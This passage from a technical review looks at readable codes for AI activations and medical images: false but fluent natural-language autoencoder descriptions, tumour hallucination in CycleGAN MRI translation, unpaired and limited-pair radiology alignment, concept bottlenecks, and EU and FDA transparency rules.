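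Lek and colleagues therefore replaced the reconstructor with one that receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise, much as De-Diffusion's decoder does with pictures. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, a description that rules out north now helps. They call this Flow-NLA. The table shows the share of claims that the text doesn't support.

| Model under study | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
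|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as useful as before for answering questions about the text, and had fewer writing defects. But well over half of their claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues concede that the new reward doesn't require claims to be supported either.

If reconstruction doesn't make descriptions true, any truth in them may come largely from the warm-up. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by changing Claude's summaries. First they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the main training phase removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. Descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every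 activation wastes some of them.

Then they told Claude to make every statement false. The resulting NLA started with an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a normal one, but nearly caught up by the end, at 0.68 compared with 0.70. By then, 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA wasn't reliable either, since its share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm-up to 7.6%.

Despite the near-tie, the false statements may not have carried all the information. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA warmed up only on the last paragraphs of normal summaries reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment also used a fairly small model and little data. Still, in this experiment, warming up on English summaries was enough to keep the descriptions in English, whether or not the summaries were true. The NLA could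 then reconstruct well without replacing false statements with true ones or keeping the true ones it started with.

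## Readable image codes in healthcare

Training by reconstruction may produce fluent descriptions full of false claims. In healthcare, the harm these descriptions do depends largely on whether the reader can check them against the image. A radiologist who reads "small pleural effusion on the right" can look for fluid at the base of the right lung. Such checks require specific wording, preferably with a location. The radiologist also needs to know which findings the system can't detect, because an accurate description can still leave out a tumour.

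A pathologist has the image too, but a digitised tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, so the words "atypical cells" are of little use without a location. The pathologist also needs to know how broadly the system uses each word. For example, CAPTOR's "tumor" included much of the supporting tissue around lung tumours.

Most patients can't check a description against a scan. They depend on plain wording and on someone else having checked the content. Regulators approve whole systems rather than individual descriptions, so they need to know how often each kind of statement is true for different patients and scanners, and whether a software update changes this.

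### Translated scans with added or missing tumours

Joseph Paul Cohen, Margaux Luck and Sina Honari showed how badly unpaired training can go wrong in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018). They translated one type of brain MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). They used simulated scans from BRATS 2013, a public collection for brain tumour research, so they knew which brains contained a tumour and had the correct T1 scan for every FLAIR scan.

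The researchers varied the share of tumour scans among the T1 images whose distribution the system had to match. CycleGAN tended to remove tumours from the scans it translated when none of these images showed a tumour, and to add tumours to healthy brains when all of them did. The researchers also ran a tumour classifier on the translated scans, so their conclusion doesn't depend on a few example pictures. A system trained on paired scans with a pixel-by-pixel error, and no distribution matching, was much less affected.

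This is the medical version of the problem with unequal proportions of dogs and cats. A discriminator that has only processed healthy T1 scans can use a tumour as evidence that a scan is a translation, so training rewards the translator for removing it. Cohen and colleagues used simulated scans and extreme proportions, so the effect in a real hospital would probably be smaller. But the proportion of scans with tumours can also differ a lot between real collections, for instance if one type of scan comes from a general hospital and the other from a cancer centre. They recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly.

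Equal proportions would not make the method safe. Suppose half of the scans in both collections show a tumour, and let $m$ be a map that removes the tumour from these scans and adds one to all the others. It leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Moriakov and colleagues prove a bound on how much such a map can raise CycleGAN's loss, even with the identity loss that penalises changes to the input:

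$$\mathcal{L}(g\circ m,\ m^{-1}\circ f)\ \le\ \max(C,1)\,\mathcal{L}(g,f)+2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\|m(x)-x\|$$

Here $g$ and $f$ are the two translators, $\alpha$ is the weight of the identity loss, and $C$ limits how much $m^{-1}$ can stretch the distance between two scans. A tumour that covers 1% of a scan and changes the brightness there by 0.3 changes the scan's pixels by only 0.003 on average. If $C$ is close to 1, getting every diagnosis wrong then adds at most about $0.006\alpha$ to the loss. The most important findings in a scan are often small, so they have little effect on a loss that averages over pixels.

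A system that writes text has the same problem if its output has to match a collection of reports. If the reports mention masses more often than the images show them, the system will report masses in some healthy patients.

### Aligning medical data without pairs

*Auto-Encoding Knowledge Graph for Unsupervised Medical Report Generation* (Fenglin Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents KGAE, a system designed to write chest X-ray reports without training on X-rays paired with their reports. It connects a set of X-rays and a separate set of reports through a knowledge graph, a network of medical findings and the relations between them. One part places images and reports in a space defined by the graph, and another writes a report for any position in that space. The researchers judged its reports to be good, and after further training on pairs, it outperformed earlier systems on two datasets.

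The knowledge graph supplies much of the information that paired images and text would otherwise supply. People chose its findings in advance, and the model needs some way to recognise them in images. Because KGAE starts with named findings, it avoids LQAE's problem of arbitrary tokens, but it can't name anything outside the graph.

Methods that rely on shared geometry don't need such a list. Schnaus and colleagues ran GeoWarP on several kinds of medical and biological data without pairs. The score is again FOSCTTM, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

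| Data | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|
| Gene activity and accessible DNA in blood cells | 0.09 |
| Gene activity and accessible DNA in four cell lines | 0.21 |
| Brain MRI and CT scans | 0.25 |
| Images of kidney cancer tissue and gene activity | 0.37 |
| Images of brain tumour tissue and MRI scans | 0.48 |
| Images of tumour tissue and CT scans | 0.49 |
| Magnetic brain recordings and words | 0.50 |

The last three results are no better than chance. The two sets of embeddings had almost no shared geometry here (CKA of at most 0.09), though that measurement is imprecise because it used only 123 to 168 evaluation pairs. The kidney cancer result is better than chance, but about 370 of 1,000 candidates would still rank above the true match, which is far from useful for an individual patient.

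The result for MRI and CT scans is worse than it looks, because both sets of embeddings came from the same image model. Comparing the embeddings without rotation gave 0.178, and centring and rescaling them first gave 0.108. GeoWarP's rotation made the match worse. Schnaus and colleagues therefore recommend their method only where no single model can process both kinds of data.

A fairly good average can hide a systematic error, as the results for the four cell lines show. In a typical run, GeoWarP separated the four groups well but swapped BJ, which are normal skin cells, with K562, which come from a patient with leukaemia. If the method had been naming the cells, it would have consistently labelled the leukaemia cells as normal and the normal cells as leukaemic.

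None of these tests matches medical images to written reports. Yin and colleagues' attempt with radiology images failed. Balestriero and LeCun also tried matching inputs to text without paired examples in 14 domains, including chest X-rays. In domains other than photographs, the correct text ranked first for at most 0.3% of inputs.

One reason may be that medical reports are so similar. Bader, Seeböck and colleagues (2026) point out in *MApLe* that reports on the same organ use much the same phrases and differ only in small but important details. A general medical text encoder places them so close together that they become "almost indistinguishable". "Calcification of the coronary arteries" and "no calcification of the coronary arteries", for example, share nearly all their words. GeoWarP mostly recovers broad groups, but in a collection of heart scans, every item belongs to the same broad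 group and the diagnosis depends on the details.

### What "limited" pairing means in radiology

The obvious remedy is to add some image–report pairs. *LLM-Guided Diagnostic Evidence Alignment for Medical Vision–Language Pretraining under Limited Pairing* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) kept 5% or 10% of the pairs in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays and 227,835 reports, and used the rest as unpaired images and reports. Ten per cent is still roughly 23,000 paired reports, so "limited" here means far more than the ten pairs used in some other experiments.

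Their method, LGDEA, uses a language model to extract short phrases for the abnormal findings in each report, such as "patchy opacities" at both lung bases. It then learns 64 embeddings, called prototypes, so that a mixture of prototypes can approximate each phrase. A second network detects possible abnormal regions in the X-ray and describes each one as a mixture of the same prototypes. When an X-ray is paired with a report, training moves the X-ray's mixture closer to the report's.

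The prototypes resemble a codebook, except that each finding is a blend of several entries. The extracted phrases are readable, but the prototypes have no names, so a reader could only infer what each prototype means from the phrases that use it.

LGDEA also spreads the known pairs to similar images and reports:

$$P^{(t+1)}=S_I\,P^{(t)}\,S_T+Y$$

$Y$ contains a 1 for every known pair and 0 elsewhere, and $P$ starts equal to $Y$. $S_I$ and $S_T$ hold the similarities between images and between reports. Suppose X-ray A has a report and X-ray B does not. If B's weight for A is 0.4, and A's report has a weight of 0.7 for itself and 0.3 for a second report, then one round links B to A's report with strength 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and to the second report with strength 0.12. LGDEA runs two rounds and uses the results as weak pairs. This is reasonable for X-rays with the same findings, but if B looks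 like A except that it lacks A's small collapsed area, B is still linked to a report that mentions the collapse.

In one test, the system had to locate the region that a phrase describes. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the correct regions, and the contrast-to-noise ratio measured how much the system's response inside the box stood out from its response elsewhere. With 10% of the pairs, LGDEA scored higher on all eight findings than every method that had used all the pairs. For an enlarged heart, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.61 for the best of those methods.

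Yan and colleagues say the same holds when the unpaired images come from a different hospital's collection, but this is inconsistent with their results. In that setting, with 10% of the pairs, LGDEA was ahead on five of the eight findings and clearly behind on fluid around the lungs (0.75 against 1.02).

The retrieval results are closer to what a reader of descriptions would get. For 1,000 X-rays with five diseases in equal numbers, the top text that LGDEA retrieved was right 56.3% of the time with 10% of the pairs, compared with 55.9% for the best fully paired method. Picking texts at random would give about 20%. So LGDEA saves a lot of pairing, but neither method would be reliable enough to describe a patient's X-ray. (Yan and colleagues also report accuracies of 79% to 90% on three other collections as "zero-shot" results, but for these they trained a classifier on labelled images.)

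Bader and colleagues had only 768 heart CT scans, each with its report, so they supplemented the data with extra knowledge. Their method, MApLe, uses keywords to sort report sentences into a few findings, such as calcification or a dilated aorta, and marks each finding as present or absent. For each finding, it fine-tunes a text encoder to separate sentences that report the finding as present from those that report it as absent. A separate program outlines the relevant anatomy in the scan, and MApLe compares each sentence only with patches from the region where the finding could occur. A doctor would therefore know which part of the heart a sentence refers to. But someone had to choose the findings and keywords first, so the system can't report any other findings.

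### Sleep recordings with ten pairs

Balestriero and LeCun's Platonic Reasoning, which retrieves existing descriptions through a map fitted on a few pairs, had its best medical result on sleep recordings. Sleep specialists divide an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, into short stretches and assign each to one of five sleep stages. With ten pairs, the retrieved text matched the correct stage with a balanced accuracy of 0.424, compared with 0.405 for the best fine-tuned vision-language model. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each stage, so guessing would give 0.2.

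This is a small lead, and the best rival's result comes from only one draw of the ten pairs. Platonic Reasoning stayed ahead of the vision-language models with 30 and 100 pairs but fell behind with 300. A plain classifier trained on the stages named in the pairs did better from 30 pairs onwards, scoring 0.599 against 0.513 with 300 pairs. Retrieving a sentence is an indirect way to label a recording if the only goal is to identify which of five stages it shows.

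The system also did not have to write much, because the EEG descriptions follow templates and the whole collection has fewer than 384 different texts. Platonic Reasoning's map added essentially nothing when Balestriero and LeCun asked short questions about the recordings. Their answering model scored 64.0 with the map and 63.9 when it instead received the text of the most similar labelled recording.

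Choosing the ten labelled recordings more carefully lowered the scores. Balestriero and LeCun grouped the unlabelled recordings by similarity and picked the most typical one from each group, a method that had helped a lot with physical simulations. On EEG, accuracy fell from 0.424 to 0.397. For lung sounds, the selected examples included only normal breathing and fine crackles, and the score on short questions fell from 53.6 to 50.7. Typical examples represent rare findings poorly, and those are often the findings a doctor most needs to know about.

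The method can caption a stretch of EEG in 32 milliseconds on ordinary processors with 0.2 gigabytes of memory, while the strongest fine-tuned rival needed 51 gigabytes on a graphics processor. A hospital could therefore run it without sending recordings elsewhere.

On chest X-rays, fine-tuned vision-language models were well ahead. The experiment also exposed a problem with scoring medical reports by word overlap. On IU X-ray, a public collection, one fixed report saying that everything was normal scored higher than any of the methods tested. Most of the wording in X-ray reports describes normal findings, so a system can score well without ever mentioning a disease. We should therefore be cautious about older results that rely mainly on such scores.

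Balestriero and LeCun therefore used CheXbert, a program that extracts the findings from a report and compares them with those in the real report. With 1,000 pairs, their system scored 0.205, ahead of one vision-language model (0.156) but behind the best one. They suspect that the image encoder represents the findings in the reports only weakly. If so, more pairs can't fully solve the problem.

The EEG and X-ray scores measure how closely the system's text matches existing labels or reports. They don't measure whether a doctor would notice the errors or make better decisions with the text.

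### Naming features that a model has learned

A system can name the features inside an image model and describe an image by listing the active ones, rather than writing a description directly. Ahmed Abdulaal, Hugo Fry and colleagues did this for chest X-rays in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024). They used a sparse autoencoder to split an image model's embeddings into features. A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, based on the reports of X-rays in which that feature was active. The system reports on a new X-ray by combining the descriptions of the features active in it.

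If a sentence in the report seems wrong, a doctor can check it by looking up the feature behind it and the other X-rays in which that feature was active. But the features' names depend on the reports paired with the X-rays, so a feature for something that regularly occurs with a disease can be given the disease's name.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, using a well-known X-ray collection. Many of the patients with this diagnosis already had a chest drain, the tube that treats it. The classifier's area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for those without. People would probably name a feature that responds to drains "pneumothorax",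 but it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Such a name fits most of the examples, so asking radiologists whether it seems to fit would not reveal the problem. A better test would give them only the name and have them predict whether the feature is active in new X-rays, including some that show drains without a collapsed lung and some that show collapsed lungs without drains. So far, few published studies have tested whether doctors can use the names of learned features to predict what those features do.

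### Explanation or validation

Some researchers doubt that doctors need explanations from AI systems at all. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin objects to using a second program to explain a model nobody understands. She argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it always matched the model, we could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. Rudin wants people to build models whose actual calculations can be followed, and argues that these are often as accurate, or nearly so.

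In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also distrust explanations added afterwards, but they draw a different conclusion, recommending thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead. Medicine already accepts treatments on this basis, including paracetamol, whose mechanism researchers still only partly understand. One of their examples of a poor explanation is a heatmap that highlights part of a chest X-ray. It shows where the model found something important but not what it found, so the doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume it was something sensible. They do think explanations can help developers find faults.

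A text code such as "fluid at the base of the right lung" has an advantage over a heatmap because it names the reported finding. But Rudin's objection still applies if the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text. A system might describe fluid correctly but base its diagnosis on something else, as with the continuous prompts whose nearest words described the wrong task.

One way to avoid this is to make the diagnosis depend only on the words. Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues tested such a design on knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model first predicts findings that doctors use, such as bone spurs, and then grades the arthritis from these predictions alone. If a doctor corrects a finding, the model updates the grade. The findings have known meanings because the model is trained with labels for every one of them, whereas LQAE does without such paired information.

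Even this design can pass on information that people can't read. The model usually gives its second stage a number for each finding rather than a plain yes or no. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that these numbers can carry extra information unrelated to the finding's name. For example, the second stage could interpret 0.71 for "bone spur" differently from 0.74, while a doctor would read both as "probably". Rounding each finding to yes or no removes much of this extra information but may reduce accuracy.

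There is also some evidence that understanding a model can make people less alert to its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. The participants weren't doctors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a readable description will make errors easier to catch.

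Ghassemi and colleagues' demand for validation seems right to me for image codes, but it has to apply to the words as well as the final diagnosis. For example, a code might include "pneumothorax" for 90% of patients who have one and 5% of those who don't. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, the word appears for 18 of them and for 49 of the other 980, so it is correct in only 18 of 67 cases, or 27%. Although the word is readable, a doctor who takes it at face value will usually be wrong, so the doctor needs to know that figure to use the word sensibly.

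### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act treats many medical devices that use AI as high-risk systems because they need an outside assessment before sale. Article 13 requires such systems to operate in a way that is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the people or organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients and its ability to provide information that helps explain an output.

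Article 14 adds that the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Neither article requires the internal code to be readable. For example, a system whose internal tokens are all surnames could still give a hospital a clear diagnosis with well-documented error rates.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The later date probably applies to medical devices, since the original timetable also gave AI in regulated products more time.

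Patients get less from the Act than doctors do. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but only for systems on a separate list of uses. That list includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024. Its non-binding principles call for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". They also stress that doctors, patients and administrators need different information. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA suggested summarising the main facts about a device in a short "model card".

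Under US law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But this exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so readable image codes would not let such software avoid FDA review.
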